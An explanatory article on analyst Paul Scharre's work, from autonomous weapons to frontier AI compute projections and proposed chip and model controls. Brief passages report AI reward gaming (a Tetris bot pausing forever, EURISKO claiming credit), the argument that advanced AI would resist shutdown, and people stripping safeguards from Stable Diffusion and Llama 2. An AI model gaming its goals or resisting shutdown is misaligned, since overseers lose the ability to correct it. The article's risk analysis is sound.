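# Paul Scharre's work on frontier AI and compute governance

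## What was Scharre's work on autonomous weapons, and how did frontier AI enter it?

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst and the executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. He became known for his work on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2022 he has also worked on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He focuses mainly on the computing power that companies need to train these models and the rules that governments could attach to it.

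Scharre, a weapons expert, was interested in AI safety before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CNAS launched its AI safety project three months before ChatGPT's release, and Scharre had published a chapter on the dangers of general AI four years before the project began. He still works on military AI as well.

### The Pentagon directive and *Army of None*

Scharre studied physics and then served in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his official CNAS biography, *Paul Scharre*. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he said he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the late 1990s and found its forecasts about neural networks fascinating but "wild-eyed and crazy". The subject became real to him in Iraq in 2007, when his unit came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a heavy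 suit, but the bomb disposal team sent a small robot, he recalled in a 2023 profile in TIME.

Scharre went on to work in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the Air Force journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, he described the policy as a cautious hedge. It approves things the military was already doing, such as running missile defenses in automatic mode, and creates a review process for new uses of autonomy in weapons. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that senior officers often talk as if a human must be "in the loop" for every strike, but that this is not official U.S. policy.

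Scharre left the Pentagon in 2013 for CNAS. His first book, *Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, came out in 2018. A reviewer for Lawfare, a national security law site, expected it to be the most important general-audience book on its topic for at least a decade.

### How he thought machines fail

Much of Scharre's later writing about frontier models rests on a view of machine failure that he developed while working on weapons. He calls AI systems brittle, meaning that they can beat any human in the conditions they learned from but fail badly just outside them. His example in 2017 was AlphaGo, which defeated the best human Go players but could not play well on a board of a different size. This is a serious problem for weapons because militaries cannot test them against an enemy's real behavior before a war starts. Even long-established systems have had accidents. Patriot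 air defense batteries killed friendly forces in a couple of incidents in 2003.

Speed makes such accidents worse. In *Army of None*, Scharre drew an analogy with stock trading. Trading algorithms react to each other in milliseconds and sometimes drive prices into a "flash crash" before any person can step in. Exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading when this happens. War has no outside authority that could call a halt, so two sides' autonomous systems might escalate in a "flash war".

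He saw limits to the analogy. Missiles and submarines take time to move, so an accident with physical weapons would probably unfold over minutes and hours, leaving people some time to react. But he thought a flash cyberwar was a real possibility. Even a slower accident could do irreversible damage, since a country under attack may not believe the attack was a mistake, or may not care.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that a human could act as the circuit breaker and shut down a swarm of robots that malfunctioned. Scharre objected that the swarm may be out of contact, or that the fault may stop it from accepting the command. A software kill switch can also have bugs, and an enemy can hack it. Only a physical switch within someone's reach avoids these problems, and most autonomous weapons will be too far away for that.

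Scharre often illustrates the value of human judgment with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov distrusted the system, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction; the satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its designers had programmed it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, objected that a modern language model knows a great deal about the world, including what is at stake in a nuclear war, and so might reason much as Petrov did. Scharre granted that it might, but questioned how reliably, since there is no training data for a surprise nuclear attack and no way to check the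 system's answer against a real one. His reply concedes that the newest models weaken the older argument, which assumed a machine that only follows fixed rules, but the testing problem remains.

Scharre's other theme is competition between militaries. If one fields faster systems, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, even if they don't trust the technology. Scharre likes to quote Work's question about what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. The same pressure can lead countries to skip testing so they can field systems sooner. Scharre does not think this amounts to an arms race in the usual sense. He told the Carnegie Council that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 percent of U.S. military spending. He worries about haste, and he admitted to TIME that this is a minority view in a national security community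 that tends to put staying ahead of competitors first.

CNAS had already built a project around that worry. Its two-year *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, supported by a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, looked at how military AI could affect stability between states and warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety. The project's commissioned papers covered attacks that fool military AI, machine learning in nuclear communications and AI systems that learn to deceive. One paper, prompted by OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model and an ancestor of ChatGPT, discussed whether researchers should hold back risky work. CNAS's work therefore touched on large language models three years before the safety project. Scharre himself still emphasized military AI at the time. In CNAS's short video *Dangers of an AI Race* (2020), he called for international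 norms for secure and reliable military AI.

### What *Army of None* has on general AI

Chapter 15 of *Army of None* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Scharre knew the AI safety literature by then. The reading list attached to his 2017 interview includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic) and colleagues.

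The chapter lays out the standard case for worrying about advanced AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1964 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that nearly every goal is easier for a system to reach with more resources and harder to reach once it has been switched off. Without special precautions, then, an advanced AI would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it had no hatred of people.

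Scharre used two real programs to show how a machine can meet the goal it was given without doing what its designers wanted. A bot that had learned to play Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost, so it never lost. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, was meant to discover useful rules for playing a game, but it gave a top score to a rule that did nothing except take credit for other high-scoring rules.

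He also covered the skeptics' views at length. David Brumley, a computer security expert, compared fears of machine self-awareness to fearing that a car driven far enough on highways might start driving itself. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional society for AI, doubted the intelligence explosion and thought the danger lay in the decisions that people hand over to machines. Scharre himself found the idea of a humanlike AI that then surpasses us suspiciously close to the old stories of Frankenstein and the Golem. He thought that machines that think like us "may prove to be a mirage". He expected narrow systems to spread over the coming decades, each far better than humans in its own field but brittle outside it.

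Scharre's conclusion didn't depend on who was right about AGI. He wrote that an AI is dangerous if it can do harm, its goals don't match what people intend, and it doesn't respond to correction. A narrow system can meet all three conditions. This is the part of the book that applies most directly to frontier models, and Scharre could extend it to them without changing his views.

In 2017 Scharre thought general-purpose learning was unlikely in the near future, though very likely within a century. Large language models proved broader than he had forecast, since the same model can write code, answer questions about biology and summarize intelligence reports. When he later spoke to the Carnegie Council, he described language models as more general-purpose systems that still fell short of human generality but were getting somewhere near understanding what people intend. He also said the safety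 of the most capable systems now concerned him more than autonomous weapons did, because the risks were in some ways potentially much bigger.

In the 2018 chapter, Scharre discussed better goals, systems that accept correction, and physical safeguards on weapons. He did not propose governing AI through the chips used to train it, an idea he came to separately.

### Compute as a source of power

Developers train a model by running a very large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Running continuously for four months, a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would perform about 10^22, and ten thousand such chips would perform about 10^26.

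Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips, data centers and large training runs. Chips are an attractive point of control because they are physical objects, whereas an algorithm can be emailed. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the most advanced AI systems need tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips, which a single company in Taiwan makes using technology from only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. He argued that governments working together can therefore control who gets the chips, somewhat as they control the plutonium and enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Almost all everyday uses of AI need far less computing power, so these controls would not affect them.

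Scharre came to chips mainly through the rivalry with China. In his second book, *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he considers which resources will matter in an age of AI as coal, steel and oil did in the industrial age. He names data, computing hardware, human talent and institutions, by which he means the organizations that turn the other three into something useful. He discussed all four in an early 2023 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. He thought people overrated China's advantage in data, because a company's data depends on the reach of its products, and American platforms have users all over the world. He said the United States had a large lead in talent because so many of China's best computer scientists move there and stay. On institutions, he recalled that Britain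 had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan before World War II but fell behind in carrier aviation because of infighting in its military.

Scharre saw hardware as China's greatest weakness. China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year, and the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 had just cut it off from the most advanced ones. He was already using ChatGPT as his example, saying that a model like that takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so a country without the chips cannot compete at the top. This part of the interview is about national advantage and hardly mentions safety. But the need for so many chips also gives regulators leverage over AI companies, just as it gives some countries leverage over others.

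### The project of August 2022

On August 17, 2022, CNAS (2022) announced a multi-year project on AI safety and stability. It covered three areas: catastrophic AI failures and how to prevent them, the Defense Department's processes for making sure that its AI is safe and secure, and opportunities for compute governance. CNAS framed the project throughout in military and governmental terms. It wanted to improve safety "in national security applications", and Scharre, then director of studies, spoke in the announcement about nations integrating a "powerful but brittle" technology. The project was largely in keeping with his earlier work on weapons, except for its inclusion of compute.

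The money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In July 2022 it recommended a three-year grant to CNAS for work on AI policy and governance, and first listed the amount as $4,816,710. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, now lists it as $5,149,398 in *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, after an update in April 2024. Good Ventures also lists a follow-up grant of $8,324,325 over another three years.

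In October 2020, before the project began, the same funding program, on potential risks from advanced AI, gave $116,744 for Scharre's own work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Through another grant, it funded a CNAS working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps to prevent wars that neither side wants. The funder had therefore treated Scharre's military subjects as part of its concern with advanced AI for some time. The grants don't show that he shared all of its views, and CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control over its work.

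CNAS soon described the project more broadly. Its July 2023 submission to the White House on national AI priorities concentrated on frontier models (CNAS, 2023). The front matter of Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), his report on future training compute, says the project covers "established and emerging risks" from AI, not only those from national security uses. It lists the original three lines of work and a fourth that CNAS had added, on Chinese and Russian decision-making.

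CNAS later renamed the project. On its current page, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, it gives no reason for replacing "safety" with "security". The change of subject matter is easier to see:

| | August 2022 | March 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | Catastrophic AI failures | Catastrophic AI failures | Dangerous capabilities (cyber, biological and others), misalignment and loss of control, U.S.–China competition |
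| Military AI | Safe, secure and trusted AI in the Defense Department | Defense Department test and evaluation | Safe, secure and trusted military AI |
| Compute | Opportunities for compute governance | The same | The same, with the aim of preserving U.S. advantage and leverage |
| Other countries | No separate line | Chinese and Russian decision-making | Chinese decision-making |
| Economic tools | None | None | U.S. economic security tools to shape the spread of AI |

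The newest version is the only one that names loss of control over AI systems, which counts against reading the new name as a retreat from safety. It also emphasizes American advantage more than was the case in 2022. Military AI has stayed on the list throughout, and the funder is the same, though it is now called Coefficient Giving.

Scharre's colleagues wrote several of the project's reports on related subjects. *Secure, Governable Chips* covers the specialized chips behind broadly capable AI systems and ways to govern AI through them. *Catalyzing Crisis* deals with AI and catastrophic risk, starting from the excitement and fear that followed ChatGPT. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the United States should keep the most advanced training at home and among close allies while supplying partner countries with computing power below that level. Another colleague,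 Tim Fist, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Markus Anderljung and others in 2023. CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a July roundup of the think tank's AI work, includes Fist's paper and lists only one piece with Scharre's name.

### The *Foreign Policy* essay

That piece is *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023), which CNAS dates to June 19. It was the lead essay of *Foreign Policy*'s summer print issue (Iyengar, 2023), and it is Scharre's first clear public statement on large models as a problem separate from competition with China.

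Scharre wrote that the best current models are not safe and that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe." He also saw power concentrating in big technology companies. Until recently, AI had spread quickly and anyone could find open-source models online, but large models need so much computing hardware that only those companies can afford to train them. Scharre thought the global balance would depend on whether AI stayed with a few actors, as nuclear weapons did, or spread to everyone, as smartphones did.

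The two parts can support opposite policies. There is a case for keeping these models in few hands if nobody can make them safe, but also for spreading them if a few companies hold them all. Scharre later described the task to the Carnegie Council as leveling the playing field as far as possible without giving powerful AI to terrorist groups and others who would use it to do harm.

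## How did he project the computing power behind future AI models, and how have the projections held up?

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, his CNAS report of March 2024, Scharre tried to estimate how much computing power companies would use to train frontier models over the following 10 to 15 years, what it would cost and who could afford it. He did this by projecting forward growth rates that other researchers, mostly at the research group Epoch AI, had estimated.

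### The inputs and the arithmetic

Scharre started from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that finished training in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost at $100 million, but that may include earlier experiments. Scharre combined this starting point with the following rates:

| Quantity | Doubles every | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
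|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 7.0 months | 5.7–8.6 months | 3.3× |
| Chip price-performance | 25.2 months | 19–35 months | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 8.4 months | 5.3–13 months | 2.7× |
| Training cost (derived from the first two rows) | 9.7 months | 7.3–13.5 months | 2.4× |

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level of performance.

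Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so Scharre derived the growth in cost. A developer can get more compute by spending more or by buying better chips. Compute was going through 1/7.0 of a doubling each month, and better chips supplied 1/25.2 of a doubling. Higher spending must have supplied the rest, so costs double every

1/(1/7.0 − 1/25.2) ≈ 9.7 months.

By 2028, 72 months after the starting point, training compute doubles 10.3 times, to about 1,200 times GPT-4's. Scharre rounds this to 1,000 times, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Costs double 7.4 times, from $50 million to almost $9 billion, which he rounds to $10 billion. To get effective compute, he multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2022. That gain is about 380-fold by 2028, which brings effective compute to nearly half a million times GPT-4's. At these rates, effective compute doubles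 every 3.8 months and passes a million times GPT-4's about four months later.

Small errors in the growth rates compound. Scharre's projected cost of a frontier training run in 2030 ranges from $7 billion at the slow end to $450 billion at the fast end. The projected dates for reaching a given level of compute vary much less, because compute grows quickly even at the slow rate. It reaches 10^28 FLOP in 2027 at the fast rate and in 2029 at the slow one.

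### When the money and the chips run out

Scharre did not think the baseline trend could last, because the cost of a single training run would pass $20 billion in 2029 and reach $50 billion in 2030 and $8 trillion in 2036. He assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if it expected a big enough payoff. Historically, only governments had spent more than that on a project. Meta put $36 billion into metaverse research from 2019 to 2022 with no guaranteed return, and the Manhattan Project cost a little over $30 billion in 2022 dollars.

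He therefore added a scenario with slower growth. In it, the doubling time for costs lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a number he admits is arbitrary, and chips stop improving around 2031, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. Training compute still reaches about 900 times GPT-4's in 2030, at a cost of $4.3 billion, so the constraints delay the thousandfold increase by only about two years. Effective compute reaches about 3 million times GPT-4's that year because Scharre assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace as before, and those improvements supply most of the gains in effective compute in the 2030s.

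### How a frontier model gets cheap

A developer matching an existing model benefits from both better algorithms and better chips. At Scharre's rates, algorithmic progress alone halves the cost every 8.4 months and better chips alone halve it every 25.2 months, so together they halve it every 6.3 months. Matching GPT-4, which cost $50 million, would therefore cost about $4 million two years later, in 2024, and about $250,000 in 2026. Matching the $10 billion model of 2028 would cost $160 million in 2031 and $10 million in 2033.

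Scharre concluded that a handful of rich companies would control the most advanced AI models, while less advanced capabilities would spread quickly. His arguments about export controls and compute thresholds depend on the same calculation. The calculation assumes that everyone can use new algorithms, but he noted that the leading companies had already begun to keep theirs secret.

### "One million times more powerful"

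Scharre wrote that his figures were projections of current trends, not predictions. He left out the revenue that AI might earn for its developers and the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. He expected new capabilities to appear in a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute, but he did not say what specific things it could do.

CNAS (2024) was less careful in its publicity, announcing the report with a headline that AI models would be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". Below the headline, it described a millionfold increase in effective computing power if current trends continue.

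Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and capability does not rise in proportion to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale by fitting their scores on 38 benchmarks. Capability rose roughly linearly over time while compute grew exponentially. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so calling one model a million times as capable as another is meaningless on it. Scharre's wording may have encouraged the headline, since his conclusion mentions a system with "one million times the performance of GPT-4".

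### The largest training runs since 2024

So far, the largest training runs have fallen below Scharre's baseline and close to his constrained scenario. The projected figures below apply his formulas to 2025 and 2026:

| Year | Baseline | Constrained scenario | Largest runs with public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP, $650 million | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, $410 million | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $490 million |
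| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, $1.5 billion | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, $720 million | Claude Mythos: 1–1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. Epoch AI's cost estimate is based on about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at roughly $2 an hour. Scharre's baseline projection was less accurate at first. It had a model passing 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, and even his slow rate put the date in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model to pass that level, in February 2025.

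The 2026 figures are rougher, because outsiders have to infer them from the number of chips a company had. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes one such estimate for a data center with 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for three months, these chips would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is about 10^27 FLOP or a bit more, at the bottom of Scharre's range for 2026.

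OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be larger. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and said it used more than 100,000 chips, but gave no FLOP figure. The chips are Nvidia Blackwells, which can each do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would need about nine months to reach the 2026 baseline. Using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but twice as fast to process, would cut that to between four and five months. Astra could therefore be near the baseline, but is unlikely to be far above it.

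Measured growth rates, however, seem to be faster than Scharre's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months rather than his 7.0. Costs grow 3.5-fold a year, compared with his 2.4-fold, and chip price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, compared with his 2.1.

The record for training compute has risen more slowly than the trend across leading models, mostly because of the starting point. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the median trend for large models at the time, as Scharre himself pointed out, and other developers spent the next years catching up. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew about 24-fold in three years, doubling roughly every eight months. The cost record has followed a similar pattern. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's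 chart of Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

### Spending has passed the point where he expected a limit

Companies have not started to run short of money, contrary to the assumption in Scharre's constrained scenario. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and the cost was growing fourfold annually. The total includes running models for customers, so it is not a training budget, but it puts a single AI developer well inside the range Scharre took as the limit for the largest corporations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year.

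Scharre had written that AI revenue might push spending past his limit. That is part of what happened, but borrowing came first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent against Anthropic's promised payments, and Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips involved, agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

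AI companies spend much of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training runs that Scharre projected. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs made up 12 percent of this spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Scharre had put the full cost of the largest models at around $100 million, only about twice the cost of GPT-4's final run. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still holds in 2028, a company that makes a $10 billion run will also need to spend about $90 billion on other research compute that year. Companies would then reach his spending limit much earlier than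 the cost of a single run suggests.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

A change in training methods explains more of the shortfall than money does. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then refine it in post-training. Until 2024, most used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then introduced "reasoning models", which learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. With $2 million of post-training, a developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training as it previously got from $200 million.

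OpenAI took this route with GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than the model before it. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while Scharre's baseline rises 35-fold between 2022 and 2025. Some models from much larger runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them. Scharre had more or less equated the largest training run with the most capable model, but for a while the most capable models came from smaller runs.

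Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because it thought post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and further gains would again need bigger runs. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, which fits what OpenAI later said about Astra.

Training compute has also become harder to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the large model's training compute. OpenAI said that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which adds to the difficulty. Such supervision is also an early form of the AI-assisted research that Scharre left out.

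Companies can also spend compute on inference, which means running the finished model, by letting it work longer on each problem. Scharre mentioned that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in steps, can improve a model after training, but his effective compute figures don't include such gains. The gains have been large. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Capability therefore grew faster while the largest training runs fell behind his baseline, and a forecast of AI capability in 2026 based on training compute alone would have been too low.

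### Algorithmic efficiency is still the least certain input

Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Their finding is only partly independent support, because Anson Ho was also the lead author of the study from which Scharre took his number.

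The cost of matching an older model depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. With chips improving as Scharre assumed, a GPT-4 equivalent in 2026 would cost about $800,000 if efficiency doubled every year and about $10,000 if it rose sixfold every year. Scharre's own figure is $250,000.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more basic problem: the gains from better algorithms depend on how much compute a developer has. For very small models, all the innovations the researchers tested, taken together, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about eight compared with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. At the scale of 2023 training budgets, they calculated that switching from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would by itself reduce it by a factor of about 350. Scharre had warned that algorithmic progress might partly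 depend on growing compute, but his projections treat the two as independent. If the new result holds for more recent innovations, his estimates are too optimistic for developers with small compute budgets. In his constrained scenario, algorithmic progress would also slow as compute growth slowed, instead of continuing to advance AI through the 2030s.

### The 2028 projection

Scharre's projection of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028 is still achievable. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent of top speed and 16-bit precision, the whole site would need about seven weeks to complete a training run as large as Scharre's baseline projects for 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Hyperion could then perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a little over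 five months, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers.

The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a 2028 model. It forecasts that such a model would have less than a quarter of the training data it needs, which would waste some of the extra compute. Scharre considered a data shortage in an appendix but left it out of his projections, because he thought companies would find new sources or generate more data.

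## What rules did he propose for frontier AI, and what did he tell Congress?

Scharre wrote his projections for policymakers and concluded from them that governments should prepare rules for models far more powerful than GPT-4 before anyone builds them.

### Why he wanted rules early

Scharre wrote that governments would almost certainly act too late if they waited for concrete harms. Laws take years to pass, while effective compute, at the growth rates he used, doubles every few months. He also thought nobody could reliably predict what a new frontier model could do before training it, and a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

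He gave examples of how quickly people can remove safeguards. Researchers soon disabled the content filter that Stability AI built into its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Someone trained an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 in only 19 hours and posted it online. Open-source developers had sometimes matched a new capability about seven months after it first appeared.

The point about recall applies only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after something goes wrong. Scharre's opponents can also use the point about foresight, since legislators who can't predict a model's capabilities don't know which models to restrict. His answer in 2024 was to start by gathering information. A duty to report a large training run is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. Licenses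 and bans, which he went on to propose too, are harder to justify this way.

### Chips, cloud computing and trained models

In his June 2023 *Foreign Policy* essay, as Iyengar summarized it, Scharre made the general case that governments had to get involved. The 2024 report is more specific, proposing export controls on chips, customer checks by cloud providers, and export controls on some trained models. The customer checks cover Chinese developers who cannot buy advanced chips but could rent them over the internet, and the model controls cover those who can do neither but could download a trained model.

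Others had proposed customer checks before Scharre. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended them to the U.S. government and credited Microsoft and AI researchers with earlier versions. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the rule would require American cloud companies to verify customers' identities, keep records and make sure foreign resellers did the same.

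Checking a customer's identity does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips. Brookings' *The Tension Between AI Export Control and U.S. AI Innovation* describes a 2023 House bill that would have banned such rentals but stalled in committee. CNAS reported that Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies on November 16, 2026. The rule came more than two and a half years after Scharre's report, which lends some support to his point about the speed of policy.

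He considered trained models the weakest spot in the chip controls. In DW's *AI*, an article on how far China trails the West, he said that anyone with access to a trained model doesn't need the chips, so the controls might become ineffective. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* gives the example of Chinese institutes linked to the military that used Meta's Llama to build a tool for processing intelligence.

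Scharre suggested that the government could apply export controls to models above a certain compute threshold. In January 2025, the Biden administration imposed such controls on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models, which had worried him most. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Denying people access to models also has drawbacks. Lawfare published a critique of a ban on foreign nationals using American frontier models, a much broader measure than Scharre's. Such a ban would push other countries toward Chinese open models like Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national model already builds on. It would also lock many of the American labs' own engineers out of their work, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. A narrower control on exporting model parameters would let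 those engineers keep working but would still push other countries toward Chinese models.

### The licensing plan

Scharre went further in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, a September 2024 opinion piece for TIME. He proposed that only authorized computing providers could acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed AI companies could use them to train the most capable models. The countries that control the chip supply chain would allow sales only to countries with their own rules, including systems for tracking chips and identifying their users.

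Along with these restrictions, he proposed wider access. Trusted researchers and small companies could use powerful models through a national cloud service without anyone releasing the parameters. Countries could also build a shared computing center for AI safety research, like the physics laboratory CERN, which 23 countries run jointly.

His model was nuclear energy, where 32 countries operate power plants but only nine have weapons. His own report shows a weakness in this comparison. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, but the compute needed to match a given AI model falls by more than half every year. Chip controls can therefore hold back the newest capabilities for a while but can't keep older ones scarce. In the report, Scharre wrote that the controls would slow the spread of AI but not stop it. He left that limit out of the TIME piece and ended it by calling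 the job "easier than many think".

A global system built on chip rules also faces a political difficulty, because a government that sees those rules as a way for the United States to compete with China has less reason to join. Scharre acknowledged that some existing chip controls were about that competition, but thought governments could use the same tools against terrorists and criminals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the American controls largely to two sources, one of them compute governance, and objects to treating the competition as zero-sum.

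### What export controls were supposed to do

Scharre estimated the effect of the controls on what he called a hardware-restricted actor, a developer that cannot get newer chips. He assumed that the controls work perfectly and leave this developer with the chips of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100. Everyone else gets twice as much computing per dollar every 25.2 months, so the restricted developer's cost disadvantage doubles at the same rate. In 2024, after 48 months, the disadvantage is 2^(48/25.2), or nearly fourfold. It reaches fivefold in 2025 and tenfold in 2027. A frontier model that costs $280 million in 2024 would cost this developer about $1 billion, and the $10 billion model of 2028 would cost it $120 billion. Even these estimates leave out the engineering problem of getting so many old chips to work together.

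The restricted developer can save money by waiting, because it still benefits from better algorithms. To train an equivalent model for what the frontier developer originally spent, it has to wait until better algorithms make up for its worse chips. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a third of the 25.2-month doubling time for chips, so the wait is a third of the time between 2020 and the model's release. The wait is 16 months for a 2024 model, 24 months for a 2026 model and 32 months for a 2028 model. Scharre himself concluded that the delay would be two to three years.

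Two of his examples seem to contain a mistake. He wrote that the restricted developer's cost of matching a 2026 frontier model would fall from over $10 billion at first to about $50 million by 2030, and that the cost of matching the 2028 model would fall from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032. He attributed both declines entirely to better algorithms. But four years of algorithmic progress at the rate he assumed would cut costs only about 52-fold, to roughly $200 million and $2.3 billion. His figures reflect a cut of about 200-fold, which would take both better algorithms and better chips. The examples therefore understate how much perfect controls would do on his own assumptions.

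### The gap in 2026

The actual gap is much smaller than two years. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In Scharre's formula, a three-month delay corresponds to a cost disadvantage of less than 30 percent, compared with the sevenfold disadvantage he had projected for 2026.

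General benchmarks may understate how far the open models lag, and Raschka's comparison leaves out any stronger models that American companies have not released. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which is still far less than 24.

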